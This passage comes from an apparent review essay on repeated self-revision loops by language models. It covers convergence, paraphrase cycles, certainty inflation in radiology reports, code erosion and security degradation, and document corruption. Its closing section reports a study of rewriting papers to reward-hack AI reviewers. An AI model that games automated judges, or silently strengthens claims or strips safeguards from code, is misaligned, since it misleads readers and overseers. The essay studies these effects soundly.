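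To measure change, they used edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of 0 means that nothing changed. With default settings, the average change Δ in each round followed a decay curve closely (R² = 0.99):

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The curve gives a change of about 6.5% in the first round (t = 0), 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third. After subtracting the curve's constant term of about 0.7%, each round's change is about 40% of the previous round's. The edits therefore level off at about 0.7% per round instead of disappearing.

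| | Default settings | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average time until this first happened | 4.7 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |
| Average change in the last round | 0.55% | 0.03% |

The first row gives the main result, but the third is a better guide to what "settled" means. With random sampling, a model may return a text unchanged in one round and edit it in the next. At temperature 0 this should be impossible, since a deterministic rule that returns a text unchanged once will do so every time. Yet all 50 abstracts came back unchanged at some point, and four changed again in the last round, so decoding can't have been fully deterministic. Rounding differences between runs are a possible cause. In Jones's very different loops, grouping the requests differently was enough to change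 the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs and 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Wu and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge the quality of the settled abstracts. It compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts, and rated the tenth best every time. The average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, and the average for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. Gemini found no change in meaning. Ten abstracts are a small sample, and no human expert checked them. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the edits. At temperature 0 most of the rewriting was over after a round or two, so the later versions differed little from the first revision, but both scores rose more after the first revision than before it.

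The instruction probably contributed a lot to the settling. The model was told to preserve every claim and number, avoid needless paraphrasing and leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, which comes close to asking for a fixed point. The abstracts had also been peer reviewed, so they needed little work. Another 15 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, settled in much the same way, so the result probably doesn't depend on authors having already polished their text with a model.

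### Paraphrases that alternate

A model told to paraphrase a text has to change it. Wang and colleagues, whose two-round pattern was described in the first section, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. In one example about the US Senate filibuster, the rule "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

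They score the pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, and Llama 3 70B, the least regular model, scored 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would also score high, so the score alone doesn't prove alternation. Stronger evidence comes from a grid of the distances between all pairs of versions, which shows that the odd-numbered rounds resemble one another and so do the even-numbered ones.

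Wang and colleagues attribute the alternation to the fact that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model given only B can easily produce A again. They tested this by giving the model the previous version along with the current one and requiring the new version to differ from both. The cycle then took three rounds instead of two. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth, also produced two-round cycles.

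The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four prompts, rotated among four models, or raised the temperature (until the output became nonsense). In another experiment, they altered 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. A more demanding prompt that called for varied grammar and sentence structure weakened the pattern but didn't remove it. Versions two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

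The method may have made settling easier, because in each round the loop kept the most probable of ten candidates generated by the model, which favours the wordings a model produces most readily. Choosing the least probable candidate weakened the cycles but also lost more of the meaning. As the loops settled, the ten candidates became more and more alike, so variety fell in what the model generated as well as in what the loop kept.

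### The telephone game

Wording can settle because the model keeps returning to the same phrase. Perez and colleagues looked at broader properties. They ran the chains described in the first section with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Under all three instructions, the response replaced the previous text. They measured each version's length in characters and used automatic tools to score its toxicity, how positive it sounded, and its difficulty, estimated as the years of schooling a reader would need.

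Toxicity soon fell to almost zero. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased texts and more when they had greater freedom. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. Difficulty could change little in one round but a lot over many.

In the fitted lines from the first section, the pull towards a resting value was strongest for toxicity among the properties. Among the instructions, it was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration", and weakest for "rephrase". This fits the two-language example, where the starting point's influence faded faster when each utterance revealed less. A request to rephrase keeps the next version close to the last one, whereas a continuation can drop most of what came before.

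Texts don't always settle at the calculated resting value. With both Llama 3 models, the positivity scores split into two groups, but a straight line can give only one resting value, which might fall between the groups, where there are few texts. Results from the first round also don't always predict later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one round, but by the ninth round Llama's was much less toxic.

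### Pictures and captions

The most pronounced settling in these studies happened in loops that alternate between text and pictures. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a short text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different from one another as possible and ran each at seven temperatures, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

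Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. It moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room, with no politics left. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night.

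The figure of 12 groups comes from a rule of thumb for deciding how many groups to use, and the same rule gave between 14 and 20 when applied to one temperature at a time. Some of the groups are also broad, such as sport and action scenes, or landscapes and animals. But the same themes appeared at every temperature, and loops built from other image generators and captioning models also ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%.

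These loops settled far from where they started. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and values near 1 mean almost no similarity, the final descriptions were 0.85 to 0.87 away from the originals. The descriptions kept changing, but after about 20 rounds the change per round levelled off at about 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. Hintze and colleagues also ran some loops for 1,000 rounds. The picture from round 100 mostly kept reappearing, with occasional jumps to another theme, which they didn't study systematically. A process with random sampling and no theme it could never leave would behave this way, staying near one theme for a long time and then leaving it by chance.

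Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may have strengthened the effect. Fifty words can't preserve most of what is in a picture, so in every round the image generator fills in the rest with whatever is typical.

### What a settled text can hide

Once revision reaches a fixed point, the text stops changing, so any mistakes and omissions remain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains of repeated translation that steadily distorted information. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but could not prevent it. Such a loop may well become stable once the difficult details are gone, because plain sentences are easier to translate back and forth than intricate ones.

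Stable wording needn't mean that every property is stable. It does when a text comes back exactly the same, but most studies, for good practical reasons, also count a near match as stable. Wu and colleagues count an abstract as approximately settled when two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the text and change the word count by less than 3%, and they suggest a rule of this kind for deciding when to stop. By that standard, every abstract settled, on average after two or three rounds with default settings.

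However, small edits can matter a great deal. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, changing "may cause" to "causes" takes five edits, or 0.4% of the text, which is less than the average change in the last round with default settings. An abstract could lose one such qualification every round and become steadily more certain while its edit distance stayed far below the threshold. Edit distance counts every character equally, so researchers need to measure certainty directly to know whether it has settled.

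## The case that repeated revision amplifies the model's tendencies

Amplification is drift that moves a property of the text further in the direction the model already tends toward or was told to go. Suppose a model paraphrasing a sentence makes it slightly firmer a little more often than it makes it slightly more tentative. Nobody would notice this in one paraphrase. But each round starts from the previous round's output and has the same bias, so the shifts add up unless something counteracts them.

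Suppose a model's tendency shifts a property by ℓ per round on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ around that average. If the rounds are independent, the average shifts add up to nℓ after n rounds, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to σ√n because random shifts partly cancel. The total average shift therefore equals the standard deviation after (σ/ℓ)² rounds. If ℓ is a quarter of σ, the tendency is hard to see in a single rewrite, but its total effect equals the standard deviation after 16 rounds.

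An opposing pull limits the total shift. If a is below 1 in the rule from the first section, a lean of ℓ per round adds up to at most ℓ/(1−a), which is ten times the one-round shift when a is 0.9 and fifty times when a is 0.98. A property can therefore settle far from where it began.

Later revisions may do little to reverse some changes. Once a hedge is gone, nothing in the latest draft prompts the model to put it back. In a program, an unnecessary helper function may stay because it does no visible harm and deleting it might break something.

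### Certainty in radiology reports and scientific findings

Belem and colleagues looked for this kind of tendency in how much certainty a text expresses. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences that state scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them from a pool that a classifier had labelled uncertain.

Existing automatic scorers, which rate one sentence at a time, gave almost everything a high score. Belem and colleagues instead had a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each rewrite with its original. The two were labeled only Text A and Text B, and the judge chose from five options running from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If one verdict favored the rewrite and the other favored the original, the pair counted as a tie.

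To validate the judge, 129 people made the same kind of comparison on 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's α was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the group's average is a better test of the judge than any one person's answers. A typical person's rank correlation with the average of the others was 0.34, and the judge's was 0.47.

A further test used sentences that other models had edited to be firmer, more tentative or equally certain. An early version of the judge recognised 91 of 100 firmer edits and 99 of 100 more tentative ones. Of the 100 edits that should have left certainty alone, it called 9 firmer and 4 more tentative. The numbers are small, but the imbalance runs in the same direction as the main result, which makes a second measure valuable. One of the older scorers found fewer changes overall and an even stronger imbalance: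 Claude Haiku 4.5 made 12.8% of radiology sentences firmer and 0.2% more tentative. (Since that scorer tends to give high marks, it may miss some decreases.)

After a single rewrite, most models had made texts firmer 1.5 to 2 times as often as they had made them more tentative. Two models were exceptions. GPT-5.4 nano was about balanced on scientific findings but strongly tilted towards firmness on radiology reports. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced on the findings and made radiology sentences more tentative more often than it made them firmer. Whether paraphrasing inflates certainty therefore depends on the model and the material.

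A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than to become vaguer, and this alone could make strengthened sentences outnumber weakened ones. Belem and colleagues ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. If room to change were the only cause, models would weaken the firmest sentences about as often as they strengthened the most hedged ones. In the radiology reports, models strengthened 25–30% of the most hedged sentences and weakened fewer than 16% of the firmest.

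Most of the shifts were slight. The models changed certainty most often when rewriting a scientific finding as a sentence for a newspaper, altering it in 44–75% of texts, but the judge rated only 4–16% as "clearly" firmer or more tentative. Small shifts matter more in a loop than in a single rewrite. Belem and colleagues also ran loops in which each model paraphrased its own previous paraphrase for five rounds, and the judge compared every version with the original.

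In the radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences firmer after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had made more tentative hardly changed. Other models' totals for firmer sentences kept rising too. In one chain, edits that each look minor changed tiny effusions that "could be" there to effusions that "may be present", and then to effusions that "are present".

In the scientific findings, the shares of firmer and more tentative sentences both jumped in the first round and then stayed roughly level. Belem and colleagues suggest that the radiology reports differ because they contain more hedging to remove, with 4.84 hedging words per 100 against 1.54 in the findings, though they don't treat this as an established cause. The instructions also differed. For the findings, models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, which forces a lot of rewording in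 the first round. For the radiology reports, they only had to paraphrase the sentence.

### What a rise from 20% to 40% implies

A share that doubles in four rounds looks as if it will go on rising. A simple example shows why it might not.

Put every text in one of two states: firmer than the original, or not firmer. If each round made 20% of the texts in the second state firmer and nothing ever changed back, 67% would be firmer after five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵). The actual figure was 40%, so something slowed the growth. Suppose that about 28% of the firmer texts revert in each round. If p(t) is the share of firmer texts after t rounds, then

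p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.20·(1 − p(t)) − 0.28·p(t) = 0.52·p(t) + 0.20

If the share starts at zero, this rule gives 20% after one round and 40% after five, then levels off at 0.20/0.48, or about 42%. The table compares it with another rule that also fits the 20% and 40% figures, in which the share rises by five percentage points in each round after the first.

| Round | With reversion | Five points a round |
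|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% |
| 15 | 42% | 90% |

Two data points can't establish either rule. The example shows only that compounding growth can have a limit. A share can double between the first round and the fifth and then be too close to 100% to grow much more.

The texts in the example may not be reverting at all. The "with reversion" column also results if only about 42% of the texts can become firmer, 48% of those that haven't yet done so become firmer in each round, and none revert. Belem and colleagues also traced individual radiology sentences from round to round, and those that became firmer rarely changed back. The difference matters in practice because a text that has become too firm may recover in later rounds only if reversion occurs.

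A level share of firmer sentences wouldn't prove that certainty had stopped rising, either. A sentence counts as firmer once it changes from "could be" to "may be", and it isn't counted again when it later changes to "are". Its certainty can keep rising without affecting the share, at least until no hedge remains.

### Programs that keep growing

A codebase has much more room to grow under revision than a sentence does. In *The highest quality codebase*, Gricha (2025) had a coding agent improve the quality of one codebase 200 times in a row. It grew from about 47,000 lines to about 120,000, although Gricha asked for quality, not new features. That is 365 lines per round if the growth was steady, or about 0.5% per round if it was geometric, but we can't tell which from the first and last totals. We also can't tell from one codebase how common such growth is. Still, 200 rounds is far more than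 most experiments run, and it is hard to attribute the total to a few early additions like the logging and shutdown routines in Woolf's puzzle program.

Orlanski and colleagues offer a much larger sample, with 15 models and 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. Besides verbosity, they measure what they call structural erosion, which is high when a few tangled functions hold most of a program's complexity. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function receives a mass:

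mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one problem with eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated logic into a separate function. This was typical of the runs, in which more and more lines repeated existing structure. Duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of other wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

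Here too, the edits got smaller without every property settling. The proportion of lines that changed at each checkpoint fell from 97% early in a run to 30% late in it, while erosion kept rising.

Some of this growth is warranted, since the task grows too. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files and ends with one that handles six programming languages. Erosion and verbosity are shares, so they needn't rise just because a program gets longer, but new features do put pressure on the existing structure. A fairer standard is human code that has also gained features over time. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects:

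| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row needs some caution because agent and human steps may involve very different amounts of work. An agent's step is a whole new set of requirements, while a human step runs between commits (saved changes) sampled at random from a project's history, up to 30 per project. The second-to-last row is easier to interpret. Erosion rose in more than three quarters of the agents' runs but in only slightly more than half of the human projects, which is about what would happen if it had little tendency to rise or fall.

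Telling three of the models to avoid clutter made their code cleaner from the start but in most cases did not stop the later rise. The section on limiting drift discusses whether feedback on complexity during the loop works better.

### Security over ten rounds

Longer and more complex programs give attackers more ways to attack. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better.

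Shukla and colleagues report a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but they don't show how they calculated it. The percentage can't be relative to the original programs, which had no vulnerabilities. Their averages by round are clearer, rising from 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first revisions to 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. In one case, GPT-4o was asked only vaguely to improve a program that queried a database. By round 2 it had simplified the queries by removing their protection against malicious input, and by round 4 it was building them by joining pieces of text, a well-known way to let an attacker in.

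But a program that starts with no vulnerabilities can only stay that way or gain some. If the model made mistakes at a steady rate, the number of vulnerabilities would rise from zero even if the model had no tendency towards insecure code and fixed as many flaws as it introduced once there were some to fix.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds, 43.7% of 96 GPT-4o chains contained more vulnerabilities than at the start. This figure also doesn't show whether vulnerabilities tend to increase or decrease, because it leaves out the chains that improved. If the number of vulnerabilities rose and fell at random, up to half of the chains would end with more than they started with.

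For three other models, Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and also gave the average change per program, which does allow increases and decreases to cancel:

| Model | Chains that ended with more | Average change per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

This measure shows almost no drift, but the problems were counted by an automatic scanner, and scanners miss some kinds of damage. When asked to simplify one program, a model deleted the function that checked user input, and the scanner did not flag the change. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code instead, it found more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42.5–52.5% of the chains. The average number of these problems rose clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 0.85 per program, but fell slightly for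 the other two models.

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports the opposite result. Five models revised their own first drafts to make them more secure. Between a quarter and a third of the first drafts were insecure. The share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round of revision, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

Different starting points explain part of the disagreement. Like accuracy in self-correction, the share of secure programs moves towards a level that depends on how often a round fixes insecure programs and how often it spoils secure ones. The share can only fall towards that level if every program starts out flawless, but it may well rise if many start with flaws. The instruction explains another part of the disagreement. Shukla and colleagues found 38 vulnerabilities under the security instruction and 158 under the request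 for features.

Amplification might still affect security indirectly. In Shukla and colleagues' programs, complexity and vulnerabilities increased together (a correlation of 0.64), with about 14% more vulnerabilities for every 10% increase in complexity. If revision makes code more complex, as the results on erosion suggest, vulnerabilities could increase even if the model has no specific tendency to write insecure code. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a request for more features can increase both complexity and vulnerabilities.

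### Errors that accumulate without a direction

A change counts as amplification only if it continues in one direction when it could have gone in the other. The changes to the radiology sentences qualify, because models could have made the sentences more tentative and mostly didn't. Bias may also qualify. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), several agents built on one model pass their answers along a chain, and the answers favour some options over others by a measurably larger margin from round to round. Other losses are better described as accumulation, in which each round adds mistakes that have no common direction.

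Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each test consists of an edit and its reverse. A model might first split a ledger into separate files by expense type, and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into one ledger sorted by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. A program written for that type of document compares the result with the original and gives a score of up to 100, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g. The model then starts the next pair of edits from its own output.

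After ten such pairs, or 20 interactions, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 and GPT-5.4 71.5. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the models preserved it essentially without loss.

Losses slowed as the edits continued, whereas they would have sped up if earlier errors made later ones more likely. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content through the first pair of edits. At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten pairs, but its actual score was 71.5. In longer runs of 100 interactions the decline never levelled off, but the loss was two to three times as large in the first half as in the second.

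The losses were also too uneven to come from a steady tendency. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total damage. A document would come through several pairs nearly intact and then lose a large piece at once. In the radiology reports, by contrast, certainty rose through many slight changes of wording, each easy to defend. A reviewer who compares a document with its previous version has a good chance of catching a large, sudden loss, but much less chance of catching a slight change of wording.

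The weaker models' errors tended somewhat in one direction, since these models mostly left things out. The stronger models mostly kept the entries but got them wrong, and a wrong figure in a ledger may be too high or too low.

Repeated translation shows the same accumulation over more rounds, though only in small models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts from news articles about four times as fast through Thai as through French. One Thai chain began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, the text said a bus had been fined $50,000. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and an explosion on the road had appeared in the story. In round 100, the compensation went to a small car, and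 the text still included the explosion.

Losses like these slow down partly because the text has few correct facts left to lose. In its hardest version, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* translates each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, using two models. The factual score fell from near 1 to 0.054 by round 10, then only to 0.04 by round 100. A graph of just the last 90 rounds would make the process look settled.

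Whether anyone notices such damage depends on how they use the text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased patients' notes five times in a row. A program that used the notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital did as well with the fifth version as with the first. But a program that assigned codes for specific diagnoses got worse as the rephrasing went on, because the model kept dropping the fine clinical details those codes depend on.

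## Does the result depend on what the model is asked to increase?

The scientific abstracts settled under an instruction to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, while the codebase more than doubled in size under repeated requests for higher quality. This difference in instructions may explain some of the disagreement about whether repeated revision settles.

Suppose y measures some quality of a text, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 100, and each round closes a fraction k of the gap between y and a target T:

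y(t+1) = y(t) + k·(T − y(t))

The instruction "Make this as formal as a contract" sets a fixed target. If the target T is 80, k is one half and the text starts at 20, its formality rises to 50, 65 and 72.5 in the first three rounds and levels off at 80. "Make this more formal" sets the target some distance d above the text's current formality. The gap is therefore always d, and every round adds k·d. In the rule from the first section, a is 1 − k with the fixed target and 1 with the moving one. With the moving target, formality keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale, the model can't make the text any more formal, or the model declines to continue.

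The prompt "Make it better" doesn't specify a target T. If the model applies the same standard for a good abstract in every round, the loop behaves as if T were fixed, but if it tries to go beyond the current version each time, T moves.

The instruction "keep the meaning" gives the model a reference text to match. When each reply overwrites the last, that reference is the latest draft rather than the original, so the model can follow the instruction in every round and still produce a final text that differs noticeably in meaning from the original.

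### Paraphrase against negation

Tacheny ran two 50-round loops from the same sentence about music, one for fluency and one for negation. They are the clearest test of how an instruction affects the result. To compare versions, Tacheny converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a vector of length 1. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Tacheny adjusted the similarity scores to match human ratings of sentence pairs. A score near 1 means that two sentences have almost the same meaning.

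In this analysis, a cluster is a run of consecutive rounds in which each version scores at least 0.8 for similarity to the one before and lies within a chosen distance of the cluster's centre. Tacheny tried distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and allowed up to two exceptions in a row.

| | More fluent | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous version | 0.82–0.95 | mostly 0.2–0.6 |
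| Similarity to the starting sentence | levels off near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | none |

The negation loop result shows at most that the text kept moving around over only 50 rounds, not that any property kept growing. Tacheny calls the loop "exploratory" and describes its movement as unbounded, but that can't be literally true of these measurements, because they use vectors of length 1, and no two such vectors are more than 2 apart.

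Tacheny published the sentences in full, and they suggest that even the wandering was limited. From round 20 to round 50, every even-numbered sentence denies that reality has a fixed order or truth, and every odd-numbered one affirms it. The vocabulary shifts from subjective and objective reality to chaos and order, but the alternation never breaks. Tacheny's cluster test could not have detected this, because it requires neighbouring versions to be similar. A better test would compare each version with the one two rounds earlier, which is how Wang and colleagues found their paraphrase cycles. Negation is also reversible, since negating a sentence twice leads roughly back to the original.

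The fluency loop changed more than its single large cluster suggests. The starting sentence had 11 words and the last had 27. Music's "power to connect people" became a "remarkable ability" to do so after one round, and by round 50 music "has been a unifying force for centuries". The phrase "cultures and generations" had become "cultures and time zones". So a loop can stay in one region of meaning while its claims get stronger and a detail goes wrong. The instruction may have contributed, since "slightly more natural and fluent" also asks for a small increase.

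Tacheny ran each loop once, on one model with 8 billion parameters. This is too little to establish the paper's conclusion that the instruction, not the model, controls the behaviour, particularly as the choice of model made a large difference in several experiments described earlier.

Perez and colleagues provide broader evidence. Their loops moved more strongly towards a resting value when the instruction gave the model more freedom, and this was also true in a follow-up experiment that varied only how much change was allowed. Raising the temperature in one model also strengthened the pull for the two more restrictive tasks, but not for free continuation, perhaps because extra randomness makes the model follow a restrictive instruction less closely. These results suggest that an instruction to "keep the meaning" weakens the model's tendencies without removing them. However, none of the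 instructions asked for change in a particular direction, so the results don't show what happens when a user keeps asking for more of some property.

### "Make it more"

In late 2023, thousands of people had ChatGPT draw a picture with the image generator DALL-E 3, then kept asking for more of some quality, for fun. Know Your Meme's *Make It More AI Trend* (2023) traces the game to a September thread in which a user asked for an ever "more rare" cartoon frog. In another thread, ordinary frogs became angry, then angrier in front of an inferno, then angrier still in a "cosmic maelstrom", and finally angry in an abstract version of space and time. A happy rabbit in a meadow ended up as a being of pure happiness that was the only thing in existence. *AI art gets even more bizarre in viral 'make it more' trend* (Fear) reports that the pictures often became so strange that it was hard to tell what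 the first request had been.

After only two requests, ChatGPT described the rabbit as the happiest imaginable, and the later pictures could outdo it only by changing the subject or the scale. One user who had looked at dozens of these threads reported that they almost always ended in space. If so, asking for "more" made pictures of noodles, frogs and rabbits converge on the same cosmic scenery as they escalated.

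Some loops stopped when the system refused to go further. A writer for Lifehacker asked for a picture of a running dog and then a faster one. The system refused the next request, with a message that the dog was already fast. When the writer started over with the fastest dog in the world, the system refused to draw a faster one. Requests for hotter coffee produced about five pictures, the last resembling a nuclear test, before the system returned a message that it couldn't represent heat any differently.

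All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from models that are three years old. People post the funniest threads, and nobody counted the dull ones. The writer also wondered whether OpenAI had changed the system after the trend became popular, so the refusals may reflect a rule rather than a limit on what the model could draw. The closest controlled experiment with text is the 12-round one described earlier, in which requests for novelty pushed Claude's plan for ocean sensors towards mysticism.

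### Eleven rounds of making arguments more appropriate

Some qualities, such as the appropriateness of an argument, have a natural stopping point, while others, such as how angry a frog is, have no obvious one. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to edit arguments from online discussions that were abusive, unserious or hard to follow. The model suggested separate edits, each of which a person could accept or reject. The training rewarded edits that kept the sentence's meaning and fluency and resembled human editing, and it also rewarded making the whole argument more appropriate.

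They then applied the model to its own output on 225 arguments until the share that a classifier labelled appropriate stopped rising, which took 11 rounds. The last column below adds their reported changes to the first-round scores.

| | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments classified as appropriate | 42% | 66% |
| Edits that kept the sentence's meaning | 92% | 85% |
| Edits that kept or improved fluency | 76% | 45% |
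| Similarity of the whole argument to the original | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The second and fourth rows show how a loop can follow a "keep the meaning" rule and still lose the meaning. Most edits stayed close to the sentence they changed, even at the end. But each round edited the previous round's output, so the changes accumulated. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that repetition pushed the arguments towards a generic kind of appropriateness and made them less fluent and less faithful to the author's original intent.

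Three English speakers nevertheless preferred the later revisions. Comparing versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, they ranked the eleventh-round version first in 82% of cases and the first-round version first in 9%. This may conflict with the fluency figures partly because those figures measure the share of acceptable edits, which can fall once the easy repairs are finished, while the readers judged the finished text. That can't fully explain the conflict, because a separate measure of the whole argument's fluency also fell. Readers who didn't write an argument may also care little that its original point has faded, so a fair test of whether revision preserves intent would ask the author.

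The gradual approach still preserved more of the original arguments than an earlier model that Ziegenbein and colleagues used for comparison. That model, trained only to maximise appropriateness, made 72% of the arguments appropriate in a single rewrite, but the rewrites' similarity to the originals was just 0.19.

### More persuasive to a model

Persuasiveness seems more likely to keep growing without limit, since someone can always want to be more persuasive. But most experiments use a model to judge persuasiveness, and a model can rate a text as persuasive even if it wouldn't change anyone's mind.

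In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve student essays and short argumentative texts in one pass, then applied 57 measures to the results. The models usually merged sentences and chose longer words. They shortened the essays by between 5% and 37% on average, but lengthened the very short texts by about 40%. We would expect this movement towards a middle length if length settles under repeated revision, although one pass can't show where it would stop. The English texts also became more negative in tone, which is surprising because other researchers have found a positive bias in model writing. Models that rated the results gave them higher scores overall than the originals for persuasiveness and coherence.

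*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated rewriting on 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper to sound more impressive without changing its methods, results or reported values. Their instructions were to make claims firmer, broaden the scope where the evidence allowed it, make the evidence and contributions more prominent, and use more formal, sophisticated prose. Each model then repeated the process on its own output, for three rounds in all. Five AI reviewers scored every version on a ten-point scale, using a standard prompt and a strict one.

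With Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, the average score under the standard prompt was 0.29 points above the original after one round and 0.41 after two. Under the strict prompt the gains were 0.46 and 0.62. If the gains had kept shrinking at the same rate, a third round would have added only 0.05 or 0.06 points, and Li and colleagues report that it added little. GPT-5.5's gains were much smaller, at 0.02 points after one round and 0.08 after three under the standard prompt, and 0.05 and 0.15 under the strict one.

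The levelling off has at least two possible causes. The rewriters had to stay within what the evidence supported, so they may have run out of claims they could strengthen. Or the claims may have kept getting stronger after the reviewers stopped responding to the change. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the automatic checks covered things like citations, labels and code, not whether the evidence still supported each sentence.

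Li and colleagues also changed one feature at a time, in both directions. Emphasising the evidence raised the reviewers' scores by 0.29 points on average, and playing it down lowered them by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19, while more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. More elaborate language made almost no difference. A loop that keeps whichever version such a reviewer prefers would therefore tend to discard more cautious versions, and could make a paper sound more certain than its results justify.

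The strict prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the effect of rewriting stayed about the same size.

Papers that a reviewer first scored between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.42 points after one full rewrite, while papers first scored between 8 and 10 lost an average of 0.88. Some of this change would happen without any rewriting. A very low score is often partly bad luck, so a second review of the same paper would tend to be higher, and the reverse is true for very high scores. A paper near the top of the scale also has little room to rise.

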